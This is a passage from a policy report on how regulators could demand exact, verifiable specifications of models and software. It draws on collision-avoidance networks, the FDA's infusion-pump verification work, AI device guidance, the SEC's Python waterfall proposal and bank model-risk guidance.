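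Christensen and colleagues tried this on two simplified systems, a horizontal one that advises pilots to turn and a vertical one that advises them to climb or descend. The networks were right at 99.65 percent of points in the horizontal system and 97.77 percent in the vertical one. With its list of errors, the horizontal system took up 4.76 mebibytes (MiB) of memory and the vertical one 222.83 MiB. They compare this with a full table of at least 4,096 MiB, which is too large for a current flight computer with 512 megabytes. Both systems produced advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, while the aircraft needs it once per second.

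The comparison makes the method look better than it should, because the full table belongs to a much larger system. The simplified systems have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million points in total. Storing one byte of advice per point, in a fixed order, would take only about 2 and 35 MiB, less than the networks and their lists of errors. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the plain table. They don't claim to have measured a production system, which would have roughly 1.2 billion points for horizontal advice and 130 million for vertical advice in each part of the system. Nobody yet knows how large its list of errors would be.

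The guarantee also covers only the points in the table. When a real situation falls between points, the program rounds it to the nearest one, while the original system interpolates between the neighbouring ones. An earlier version of the method, by other researchers, proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

An exhaustive comparison is excellent evidence under EASA's objectives. Applicants are supposed to give a generalisation bound, and the usual bounds are too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues can give a bound of zero at the points in the table. The value of this evidence still depends on the table being right. Zietsman notes that the collision table assumes that sensors are perfect and that aircraft manoeuvre within certain limits, so agreement with the table guarantees nothing if those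 assumptions fail.

The method could suit a bank that trains a fast network to imitate a slow pricing program with three or four inputs, because the slow program would supply the right answers. The method would not suit the loan model, which has no table to imitate. Even with a table, 30 inputs with ten possible values each would give 10³⁰ combinations, too many to compare.

### What hospitals and banks could borrow

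The demand for an exact model description isn't specific to aircraft. A hospital or bank could define every operator in its model, state how closely the deployed program must match those definitions, and test the match on past cases.

Statistical requirements are harder to transfer. The relation between a helicopter's weight and the power it needs to take off comes from physics and will be much the same next year. But a recession can change how income relates to the chance of default, even if the model stays fixed and every input is in its usual range.

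Aviation engineers define the operating conditions in advance, and the helicopter program marks its output as invalid when an input falls outside them. A ward alarm could easily do the same for a pulse reading of 600. But a patient with an unfamiliar disease may have ordinary readings. Valot and colleagues' system includes a separate model to detect unfamiliar combinations of inputs, but that model uses unsupervised learning, which the draft standard doesn't cover.

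The aviation industry can also spread the cost of certification. One standards body alone, EUROCAE, brings together close to 500 member organisations and about 5,000 experts, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A manufacturer can develop one model from the records of its worldwide fleet, certify it and install it in many helicopters. A company that sells the same alarm to hundreds of hospitals could spread the cost in a similar way. But Epic advised hospitals to train its revised sepsis model on their own patients, which gives each hospital a different set of weights to validate. Small lenders that build their own models also have to do the work themselves.

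On the scale that aircraft engineers use, a failure that could kill even a few people normally requires level B, which the first edition of ED-324 will exclude. A hospital ward alarm might rank lower if nurses still make their rounds and would notice a deteriorating patient without it, much as the cruising-altitude network stays at level D because of the pilot's judgement. If the hospital cuts those rounds because it has the alarm, a missed warning could kill a patient, and the draft offers no agreed way to certify a model for that role.

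## Health care: what regulators have asked for and could ask for

Researchers at the FDA have helped to specify a medical device precisely enough to prove properties of it, though it contained no machine learning. The device was an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's body at a set rate. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) took the pump's specification from a diagram to working hardware. Three of the seven worked at the FDA. Pumps were a practical choice because firms had carried out 87 pump recalls between 2005 and 2009 to fix safety problems, as Kim and colleagues note in a poster on the project.

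### From a reference model to a working pump

The project began with hazards and requirements written in ordinary English. Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2009) compiled an early set in *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* and planned to build formal models and tests from it. Kim and colleagues worked on pumps that let patients press a button to give themselves an extra dose of painkiller, called a bolus. The FDA supplied 97 safety requirements and a reference model for these pumps.

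The reference model is a state machine, a diagram of the states a pump can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Its main part covers four stages: a power-on self-test, a drug check, dose entry and infusion. Together they have more than 50 states and 100 transitions.

Kim and colleagues translated this part into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A simplified piece of the infusion stage looks like this:

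```
infusing  →  paused        when someone presses pause; set clock x to 0
paused    →  infusing      when someone presses resume
paused    →  pause alarm   when x passes t minutes
```

The FDA's model had transitions for such timeouts but didn't specify how long they last, so Kim and colleagues took the limits from the safety requirements and filled in numbers. They also added timeouts that the model lacked, such as one for a nurse who stops halfway through entering a dose. They did all this by hand because no tool could translate between the two notations, and they didn't aim for an exact copy. Their proofs are therefore about the translation, and people can relate it to the FDA's original only by reading the two models.

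They then wrote requirements as logical formulas. Here are two of them in words:

```
always:     not (self-test running and bolus requested)
leads to:   paused for more than t minutes  →  pause alarm
```

The first must be true in every state the automata can reach. The second means that whenever the left side becomes true, the right side eventually does too. A program called a model checker tested the formulas against every possible run. Kim and colleagues modeled the outside world as another automaton that can press any button or cause any fault at any moment, so the results don't depend on users behaving sensibly.

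The modified model satisfied all 20 requirements that they formalised and checked. But one requirement, in English, forbids a bolus whenever the pump is alarming, while the formula they print for it mentions only the alarm for an unknown drug. Unless they checked the other alarms separately, a pump that gave a bolus during an empty-reservoir alarm would pass.

Another tool generated C code from the verified automata, but only for a closed system, in which the patient and the nurse are part of the program. Kim and colleagues removed the automaton for the outside world and wrote "glue code" by hand to pass button presses to the generated program and supply it with a clock. They call this the most error-prone part of the method. They argue that the glue code preserves the automata's behaviour but didn't prove it.

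So Kim and colleagues tested it on a prototype built from a used pump. A separate computer sent the prototype inputs and compared its states with those of the automata. To test the pause alarm, for example, the tester first had to pause the pump. To find the inputs that would do this, they used the model checker to try to prove that the pump could never be paused. The proof failed, and the counterexample was a sequence of inputs that paused the pump. The tester then waited longer than t minutes and saw the pump enter the alarm state.

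There is no sign that manufacturers ever had to use any of this. On its page about the project, the FDA calls it research and says firms can use or adapt the models to verify their own pumps. The agency does review firms' development processes and testing, but it acknowledges that examining the process gives only "indirect insight" into the software and that comprehensive testing is possible only for the simplest systems. It also says engineers can prove that software derived from a verified model conforms to that model. This was harder than it sounds, as Kim and colleagues' glue code shows.

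### Why 77 requirements were left unproved

Kim and colleagues sorted the 97 requirements into four groups:

| Group | Number | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalised and proved | 20 | No bolus while the pump is alarming | None |
| Can be formalised, but not checked on this model | 23 | After a fault, the pump stops at once without finishing its stroke | The model doesn't describe strokes in enough detail |
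| Can't be formalised, but can be checked on the finished pump | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time | The requirement concerns details of the implementation |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow rates should be "minimal" | Nobody has said how small "minimal" is |

A more detailed model could make the second group checkable, which would raise the total to 43, or 44 percent. The third group seems partly a product of the method. For example, a tool made for reasoning about stored data could check the exact statement "For every entry in the log, the recorded time equals the clock reading when the pump wrote it." The figure of 20 therefore reflects the limits of one model and one model checker more than the limits of formal proof.

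Many of the requirements in the last group need a decision rather than better mathematics. For example, a doctor or engineer has to say how long an interruption at a low flow rate can last before it harms a patient. A firm that tried to formalise the requirement would discover that this decision was missing, even if it never proved anything.

The pump is also easier to specify than the ward alarm, because its designers could state in one sentence what it should do when the reservoir runs low.

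### A record of each step

The FDA has also supported a standard way to describe workflows in another field, genetic sequencing. High-throughput sequencing machines read huge numbers of DNA or RNA fragments, which programs then assemble and interpret in many steps. FDA reviewers had trouble comparing these analyses because there were so many programs, each with its own settings. *Electronic Submissions; Data Standards* (July 2020) announced the agency's support for IEEE 2791-2020, usually known as BioCompute. Companies can use it to describe sequencing analyses in applications for drugs and biological products such as vaccines. The notice doesn't require them to, and it doesn't cover medical devices.

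A BioCompute record is a structured text file with eight parts, called domains. Five are compulsory in any record that follows the standard:

| Domain | What it records | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Name, version, authors and review history | Yes |
| Usability | The purpose of the analysis, in plain language | Yes |
| Description | The steps in order, with the program used for each | Yes |
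| Execution | The scripts and software needed to run the analysis | Yes |
| Input and output | The files that go in and come out | Yes |
| Parametric | Settings that differ from a program's defaults | No |
| Error | Known limits and error rates | No |
| Extension | Anything else, in a form the user defines | No |

Suppose a company tests an antiviral drug and wants to know whether the virus has become resistant. Its record might list a program that aligns the fragments with a known genome, then a second program that reports mutations, with the setting "minimum depth 20". A reviewer can see which version of each program ran and on which files, but the record doesn't define "depth". One program might count every fragment that covers a position, while another first discards duplicates, so the two could report different mutations with the same setting. To find out what the number means, the reviewer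 has to read the program's manual or code.

Software can check a BioCompute record against the standard, but this only establishes that the required parts are present and have the right form, so a record that names the wrong file can pass. The record is machine-readable and much more formal than prose, but it does not have a formal semantics.

Such a record would still be useful for the ward alarm. If the hospital listed each preparation step with its inputs and outputs, an outsider could see that the step that fills in missing blood tests had received the whole table, including the test patients. Kapoor and Narayanan found that readers couldn't detect this kind of leakage from published papers. The record would not help if one long script did all the preparation.

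There is little evidence that BioCompute improves reviews. In *Updates to the BioCompute Tools and Guidelines for Use*, Keeney, King and colleagues report that more than 400 people have taken part in its community and that three FDA centres have adopted it to reduce delays in processing submissions. They say a pilot with the FDA and companies to test whether it makes review smoother is still being designed. Several of them work for companies whose platforms produce BioCompute records.

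### What AI devices have to document

No rule for AI in medical devices demands a formal semantics, but four documents set out what a manufacturer should record. They differ in legal force and in the parts of a workflow they cover:

| Document | Force in December 2026 | Levels it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft recommendations | All five, mostly in prose |
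| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final recommendations; a plan is optional | Data, training and future versions of the trained model |
| IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard that the FDA recognises | Execution, and the intended behaviour of the software as a whole |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Law, but the duty for medical devices starts in August 2028 | Data, training, trained model and intended behaviour; little on execution |

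The first is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a draft about what a firm should submit when it wants to sell an AI device. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put it on the second-tier list.

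The FDA asks firms to explain where each record came from, how they cleaned the data and how they treated missing values. Firms should process test data only in ways that match what the finished device will do. In the draft, the FDA warns about data leakage and recommends keeping test data away from the developers. In general, test data should come from different hospitals than the training data, and the FDA suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Using different hospitals helps prevent leakage and can also reveal a model that works only at the hospitals that supplied its training data. The FDA asks firms to describe these controls, but not to prove or automatically check that they worked.

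Firms should report the model's inputs, outputs, architecture, parameters, preprocessing and thresholds, and describe how they trained it, including the loss function and other settings. The description should be "sufficiently detailed to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". The word "equivalent" is a problem because D'Amour and colleagues' kidney-injury models scored about equally well but could still rely on different things. The draft's list of training details doesn't include the random seed.

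The draft touches on semantics preservation in its advice on version history. It advises firms to list any differences between the model they tested and the one they release, and to assess how these could affect safety. If a firm tested its alarm in 32-bit arithmetic and released a 16-bit version, the FDA would presumably expect the firm to report the change. The agency doesn't say how closely the two versions' outputs must agree.

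Two associations of device makers object that the draft treats all devices alike. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), they want advice for simpler systems as well as complex ones. Their complaint is fair when applied to a long list of required documents, but simpler models are easier to define exactly. A logistic regression with 30 inputs can be defined with 31 numbers and one formula, which is shorter than most descriptions of how a firm trained it.

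IEC 62304, first published in 2006, is an international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm it could contribute to: A for none, B for injury that isn't serious, and C for serious injury or death. Manufacturers must write requirements, test the software against them and control changes. For class C, they must also produce a detailed design of each software unit. Since a 2015 amendment, they may consider safeguards outside the software when choosing the class. The ward alarm's class could therefore depend on the nurses' rounds, as it could on the aviation scale.

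The standard fits the program that loads the model and pages the nurse, but like DO-178C it fits the model itself poorly, since nobody designs the weights unit by unit. Its most relevant idea may be "software of unknown provenance", which includes libraries that the manufacturer didn't develop under the standard. For classes B and C, the manufacturer has to state what it needs each such library to do. For a machine-learning library, it could meet this requirement by writing down the exact meaning of every operator its model uses, but a few sentences of prose would also meet it.

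Of the four, only the EU AI Act is a statute. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk system must document the system's general logic, its main design choices, where the training data came from, how people labelled and cleaned the data, and how the system performed in tests, with signed and dated test reports. The provider must also state what the system is designed to optimise for. An honest answer could have exposed the use of cost as a stand-in for medical need. The Act doesn't require mathematical definitions for any of this, and a provider can describe the "general logic" in prose.

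These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. European standards bodies therefore have some time to settle how exact the descriptions must be.

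### Plans for models that don't exist yet

Retraining creates a problem for any approval, since the new model is a different function. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes its intended changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

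A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains must be specific, limited, verifiable and within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also has to say whether updates happen automatically and whether every hospital gets the same ones. The second part is a protocol for carrying out the changes. The National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists its contents as data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. An earlier FDA version of the guidance also has a section on tracing each planned change to the matching part of the protocol. The third part assesses how the changes could affect safety and effectiveness.

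For the ward alarm, the conditions for releasing a retrained model might be these:

```
AUC on patients kept out of training    ≥ 0.80
pages per 100 patients per day          ≤ 6
f₆(x) ≤ f₁₂(x) ≤ f₂₄(x)                 for every patient x
```

The manufacturer can test the first two conditions on past patients. A verifier might prove the third, the logical constraint on risks over longer periods. Together, the three conditions partially specify models that nobody has trained yet. This would suit a product like Epic's revised sepsis model, because every hospital's version would have to meet the same conditions.

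Under a plan like this, the manufacturer could still try one model after another on the same held-out patients until one passed. The protocol should therefore limit how often anyone may use those patients' data, as Roth's grammar does within a single session. The final guidance also has a new section on version control, according to RAPS (2024). This matters because a nurse who reports that a model missed a patient's deterioration needs to know which version was in use.

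Of the documents above, the change control guidance is the most natural place for formal rules. Manufacturers already have an incentive to write conditions that anyone can check, because a clear plan can save them from filing a new application.

### Utah's short list

Some regulators restrict what an AI system may do without regulating how it works internally. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the state's pilot with the company Nolla Health, which began on 5 October 2026. An AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company calls a first in the United States. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. Utah had already let another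 company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

The list works like the checking program that a hospital can put between a language model and its users. It doesn't prevent a wrong choice among the permitted drugs, or the use of an acne cream on a rash that isn't acne, and the physicians are there to catch those errors.

If the reviewing physicians find no unsafe prescription among the first 100 patients, the rule of three puts the true rate at no more than about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. After 500 patients without one, the bound is about 0.6 percent. Those bounds may be good enough for skin creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but they would be far too loose for chemotherapy. The bounds hold only if the physicians notice every unsafe prescription and the company doesn't change the model in the meantime.

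The scheme would work poorly for the ward alarm. The alarm can only page a nurse, so its list of permitted actions can't be shortened. Its worst error is failing to page a nurse when a patient is deteriorating. A doctor who reviewed every page would find the false alarms but not the patients the alarm missed. To find those patients, the hospital would have to examine a large sample of the patients for whom the alarm did not page a nurse, because few of them deteriorate.

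The FDA is considering a similar emphasis on consequences for devices that use generative AI, which includes systems that write text. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the approach "competency-based". The agency proposes to rate each device on two axes: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for refinements. Nolla's system would rank high for independence and fairly low for harm. A system that adjusted insulin on its own would rank high on both, and a regulator could make its strictest demands for exact definitions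 and proofs only of devices like that.

### Where a duty could fit

The FDA wouldn't necessarily need a new statute to require exact descriptions. For moderate-risk devices, it can set "special controls", which are conditions in a regulation that every device of a given type must meet. The agency published such controls for two kinds of analysis software on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). One predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, a treatment that deliberately destroys tissue. The other analyses pictures from a swallowed camera, and its controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

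An older regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, comes closer to requiring a definition of the model. It covers software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, and it requires a detailed description of the algorithms, including their inputs, outputs and major components. "Detailed" could mean several pages of prose or a complete list of operators and weights. The FDA could specify what it means for one type of device at a time, starting with those whose models are easy to define, such as risk scores based on logistic regression. The process is slow, since the FDA first applied its classification of the capsule software in December 2023 and took almost three years to write it into the regulations.

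Changing the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance would be quicker. The agency could ask for enough detail to compute the model's output for any input, as well as enough to produce an equivalent model. Reviewers could then check the firm's examples against the function itself. The same request could cover how each patient's data is prepared, including what the device does when a blood test is missing. The guidance wouldn't bind firms. Manufacturers would probably resist handing over their weights, so the agency would have to keep them confidential, as it already does with trade secrets.

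The infusion-pump work suggests a second request, for the ordinary software around the model. A hospital could require that the alarm alert the ward if no reading has arrived for 30 minutes, and that it page a doctor if no nurse responds within five. Like the pump's rules, these concern states and clocks. Kim and colleagues let the outside world do anything at any moment, and a firm could likewise treat the learned model as an input that may produce any risk at any time. A proof that the software follows the rules would then remain valid after every retraining. It would rule out failures in which the model gives a correct warning and nobody receives it, but it wouldn't show that the alarm recognises the right patients.

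Most of these routes start with a company that wants to sell a device, but a hospital's own engineers built the ward alarm in this example. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Such a framework could begin by requiring hospitals to keep the exact model file, the code that prepares the data and a log of which version was running. A hospital could do that at little cost. After a death on the ward, investigators could then compute what the alarm should have reported and compare it with what the nurses saw.

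## Finance: what regulators have asked for and could ask for

In April 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further than any of these health regulators. It proposed that companies file part of the contract behind an asset-backed security as a computer program that any investor could run. Asset-backed securities turn a pool of loans into investments. The bank in the running example could sell its loans to a separate company, which could then issue such securities and would pay the investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments.

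### A payment waterfall in three lines

Issuers usually divide the securities into classes. Each month, the money goes to the first class until the contract's limit is reached, and whatever is left flows down to the next, so people in the business call the payment rules a waterfall. Suppose borrowers repay $70 million of principal in a month when classes A, B and C are still owed $50 million, $30 million and $20 million:

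```
class A:  min(70, 50) = 50,  leaving 20
class B:  min(20, 30) = 20,  leaving 0
class C:  min(0, 20)  = 0
```

This arrangement is sequential pay. Under pro rata pay, each class gets its proportionate share, which here would be $35 million, $21 million and $14 million.

Many contracts switch from one arrangement to the other when too many borrowers default. For example, a contract might switch to sequential pay "if defaults exceed 5 percent of the pool". If the pool began at $200 million, has shrunk to $100 million, and has had $8 million of defaults, then defaults are 4 percent of the original pool but 8 percent of the current one. Class C receives $14 million if "the pool" means the original pool, and nothing if it means the current one.

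### What the SEC proposed, and why

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2010), would have made most issuers file their waterfall as Python source code. Investors would have been able to enter their own assumptions about interest rates, defaults, early repayments and the losses on each default, and load a file of data on the individual loans. The program would then have returned the amount and date of every payment to every class until the securities matured. Issuers would also have had to supply sample inputs with the expected outputs, so that investors could check that the program worked.

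At the time, investors received only a prose description of the waterfall. To value a security, large investors typically simulate many possible futures for the loans and run each one through the waterfall. An investor without a program had to turn the prose into an algorithm and then into code, often with too little time before the sale. Smaller investors couldn't afford to do this, and the SEC expected that some investors who tried would make mistakes. It believed that issuers or their underwriters generally had such a program already but had no duty to share it. Investors who couldn't do their own analysis relied on credit rating agencies, whose ratings of mortgage securities had just failed badly in the financial crisis.

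The SEC did not plan to test the programs before issuers filed them. It also wanted to keep the prose description, and warned that "the accuracy of one would not compensate for inaccuracies in the other". That gave issuers a reason to be careful with both, but an investor who found a mismatch would still have had to check the underlying contract to learn which was right.

### Python had no formal definition

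The SEC chose Python because the interpreter that runs Python code is free and the code stays in readable text. The SEC's filing system rejects compiled programs for security reasons.

Two computer scientists who wrote to the SEC that April liked the idea of a program but disagreed with the choice of Python. One pointed out that Python had no standard specification, and that the nearest thing was the source code of its main interpreter, more than 360,000 lines of C that the developers kept changing. The meaning of a reference waterfall program written in Python would therefore have depended on a far larger program. This commenter recommended a language with a mathematical definition precise enough for proofs. The other noted that Python was really a family of languages with several implementations, and advised the SEC to list its requirements before choosing a language.

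This was a practical problem. Versions 2 and 3 of Python were both in use in 2010, and they divide whole numbers differently. Here is class B's pro rata share of the $70 million:

```
30 / 100 * 70        Python 2:  0        Python 3:  21
```

Python 2 rounds 30/100 down to 0 before it multiplies. The SEC could have removed this particular ambiguity by naming a version, and a good set of sample outputs would have exposed it, but naming a version would not have provided a basis for proofs. Researchers had already published a small language for financial contracts in 2000 that provides such a basis by defining the meaning of each contract from the meanings of its parts, much as Scott and Strachey did with numerals.

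### Objections from the industry

The American Securitization Forum's *Supplemental Comment Letter* (2010) gives the views of issuers, investors and software vendors separately because the trade body's members couldn't agree.

Issuers worried most about liability. The program would have been part of the prospectus, where US securities law can hold an issuer strictly liable for a material misstatement, so a programming error could have been expensive even for a careful firm. Issuers also objected to the "collateral engine", the part that turns assumptions about the economy into borrowers' future payments, because no contract states what it should return. They objected less to coding the payment rules, which anyone can compare with the contract.

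They also objected to the cost, saying that almost no issuer had such a program and that vendors had spent tens of millions of dollars on theirs. Even the vendors' programs deliberately left out unlikely contingencies. One issuer said that a program as precise as the SEC wanted would be "a map as big as the city it seeks to depict". Credit card securities were a further difficulty because their pools keep changing as customers borrow and repay. Issuers doubted that the market would survive the rule.

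Investors supported the proposal. They expected code to be more precise than the prospectus and thought trustees could use it to check each month's payments. But they insisted that the provisions in the program be the ones that control the deal. Some investors questioned whether deals with contracts too complicated to model should happen at all.

The vendors' figures suggest a compromise in which the rule would cover only the waterfall. Their model of a single deal typically has between a few hundred and several thousand lines of code, while an engine that projects the borrowers' payments can have more than half a million. They said that limiting the rule to the waterfall would dramatically reduce both cost and liability. It would also have covered exactly the part that has a right answer. The SEC never made clear how much of an engine it wanted, and it probably lost some support as a result.

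### Bubb's critique

Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, criticised the proposal in a January 2015 report. Intex Solutions, which sells the standard software for modelling mortgage securities, paid for the report. It is attached to an SEC staff memo about a meeting with the company that April (Cheng (2015), in *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc*).

Bubb argues that the SEC had found no market failure to correct. The SEC had claimed that issuers knew more than investors, but issuers already had to disclose the payment terms and, since 2014, data on individual loans. Investors could buy the software from Intex, Bloomberg and others. Bubb also finds the SEC's cost estimate implausible because it assumed that each new deal would take only two hours of programming once an issuer had set up its system.

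His best argument is that even a perfectly specified waterfall would have projected optimistic payments before the crisis, because the house-price forecasts fed into it were optimistic. In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers forecast that a pool of risky mortgages would lose 17.1 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. They understood the securities well enough, but they gave that scenario a probability of only 5 percent. Issuers with good software also kept large amounts of these securities, and Citigroup had lost about $43 billion on mortgage-related assets by May 2008.

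The argument about market failure is weaker. Bubb treats the prose terms as complete information, but two vendors could code "5 percent of the pool" differently without their customers or the issuer noticing. Intex also had an obvious interest in opposing the proposal, which would have required issuers to publish for free something close to what Intex sells. Bloomberg, a competitor that had just added Python-based tools, supported it.

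At the meeting, the SEC staff also received a page that set a prospectus clause beside its Python equivalent, with the question of which was more transparent. The clause requires the issuer to pay five classes in order, each until its balance reaches zero. Most people would find it easier to read than the Python, which takes up most of the page. But the Python also records how much each class is short when the cash runs out, and the clause doesn't. Much of the code's clutter comes from Python itself, since each class simply receives the smaller of the cash left and the balance owed.

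### What became of the proposal

The SEC had by then dropped the requirement from its package of reforms. SEC (2011) reported support from investors such as the pension fund CalPERS, and objections that the requirement was unclear, costly and a source of liability. The SEC planned to propose it again separately. The final rules of 2014 didn't include it either, although the unadopted proposals formally remained outstanding, according to the law firm Skadden's *SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II Rules* (2014). When the SEC (2025) asked for comments on its rules for asset-backed securities, it asked about loan data and definitions, but its list of topics didn't include a waterfall program.

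The same release contains evidence about the issuers' warning that strict rules would drive them into private markets. The last registered offering of private mortgage securities was in June 2013, more than a year before the SEC adopted its 2014 reforms. Market participants often blame the lack of offerings on the loan-level data those reforms require, which can run to 270 items for each mortgage. Securities backed by car loans and credit cards continued to sell in the registered market. The disclosure rules can't have caused mortgage issuers to leave that market, though they may be keeping them from returning.

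### US guidance on bank models

A lender that keeps its loans never has to publish a waterfall, but bank supervisors are still concerned with the models it uses to make those loans. They want banks to control model risk, the chance of losing money through decisions based on a model's output. From April 2011, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

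| Topic | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Guidance, phrased as what banks "should" do | Principles; a bank that ignores them faces no criticism for that alone |
| Spreadsheets | Warned that they are especially prone to model risk | Simple spreadsheet arithmetic isn't a model |
| Rule-based software | No express exclusion | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it |
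| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand how the model works | "Adequate" |
| Review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and changes warrant |
| Vendors' models | Bank may not see the code and relies more on other tests | Bank may not receive the code, data or methodology but still validates |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

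The guidance's force has changed less than it appears, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 under which examiners don't criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The agencies can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. The new text is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so a small lender may hear little about it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several other documents, including a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

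Vendors could keep their code secret under the old guidance too. Banks are still supposed to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. This comparison can show whether a credit score predicts defaults, but without the code or an exact description, a bank can't establish that the vendor's program computes the function the vendor describes.

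The exclusion of rule-based software is the most awkward change for anyone who wants exact definitions. A payment waterfall follows fixed rules and contains no statistics, so it probably no longer counts as a "model". Neither does a program that refuses every application above a certain score. People can specify these parts of a bank's workflow completely. The agencies had a sensible reason to separate them from statistical models, which can fail even when the code is right, but their model guidance now covers mostly the parts that are hardest to specify.

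When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they also promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. There is no clear sign that they have published it. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) reports that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast, and argues that banks must deal with the risks anyway.

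Bank examiners had also begun to ask about AI on routine visits by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC (2026) has also written a framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. The framework has sections on permitted uses, testing, documentation and the extension of model risk management, so it covers some of the systems that SR 26-2 excludes. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) describes a broader effort by banking regulators to contain AI risks.

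### The spreadsheet that divided by a sum

An error at JPMorgan shows why simple arithmetic can matter. In early 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. It measured the portfolio's risk using value at risk, an estimate of the amount that losses should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. A new model for calculating this figure ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand.

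The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that one spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 2 to 3 percent, the results would be

```
intended:     (3 − 2) / ((3 + 2) / 2)  =  0.4
spreadsheet:  (3 − 2) / (3 + 2)        =  0.2
```

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change. The investigators concluded that this probably halved the estimated volatility and so lowered the value at risk. When the bank adopted the new model, the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, though the new model also differed from the old one in other ways. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

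An exact specification would have caught this error, because someone would have had to write down the intended formula, and a single test with any two different positive rates would then have failed. The reviewer needed a statement of what the formula was supposed to compute, written independently of the formula, as De Millo and colleagues called for. A formal semantics for the spreadsheet language would not have been enough, because the faulty formula had a clear meaning.

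The specification would not have shown that the portfolio was too large or that the traders' strategy was unsound. Value at risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose on an ordinary bad day, and the office lost its money over several months. A correct figure might have alarmed managers sooner, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented the loss.

SR 11-7, which included a warning about spreadsheets, was already in force and didn't prevent the mistake. Under SR 26-2, the whole value-at-risk model would still count as a model because it rests on statistical theory. But a bank could now more easily treat a spreadsheet that feeds such a model as simple arithmetic and leave it out of the review.

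### Canada, Britain and the European Union

Other countries have rules with a wider scope. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, finished revising its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The revised guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to insurers as well as banks, and expressly includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Institutions are to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and match the depth of documentation and review to that rating.

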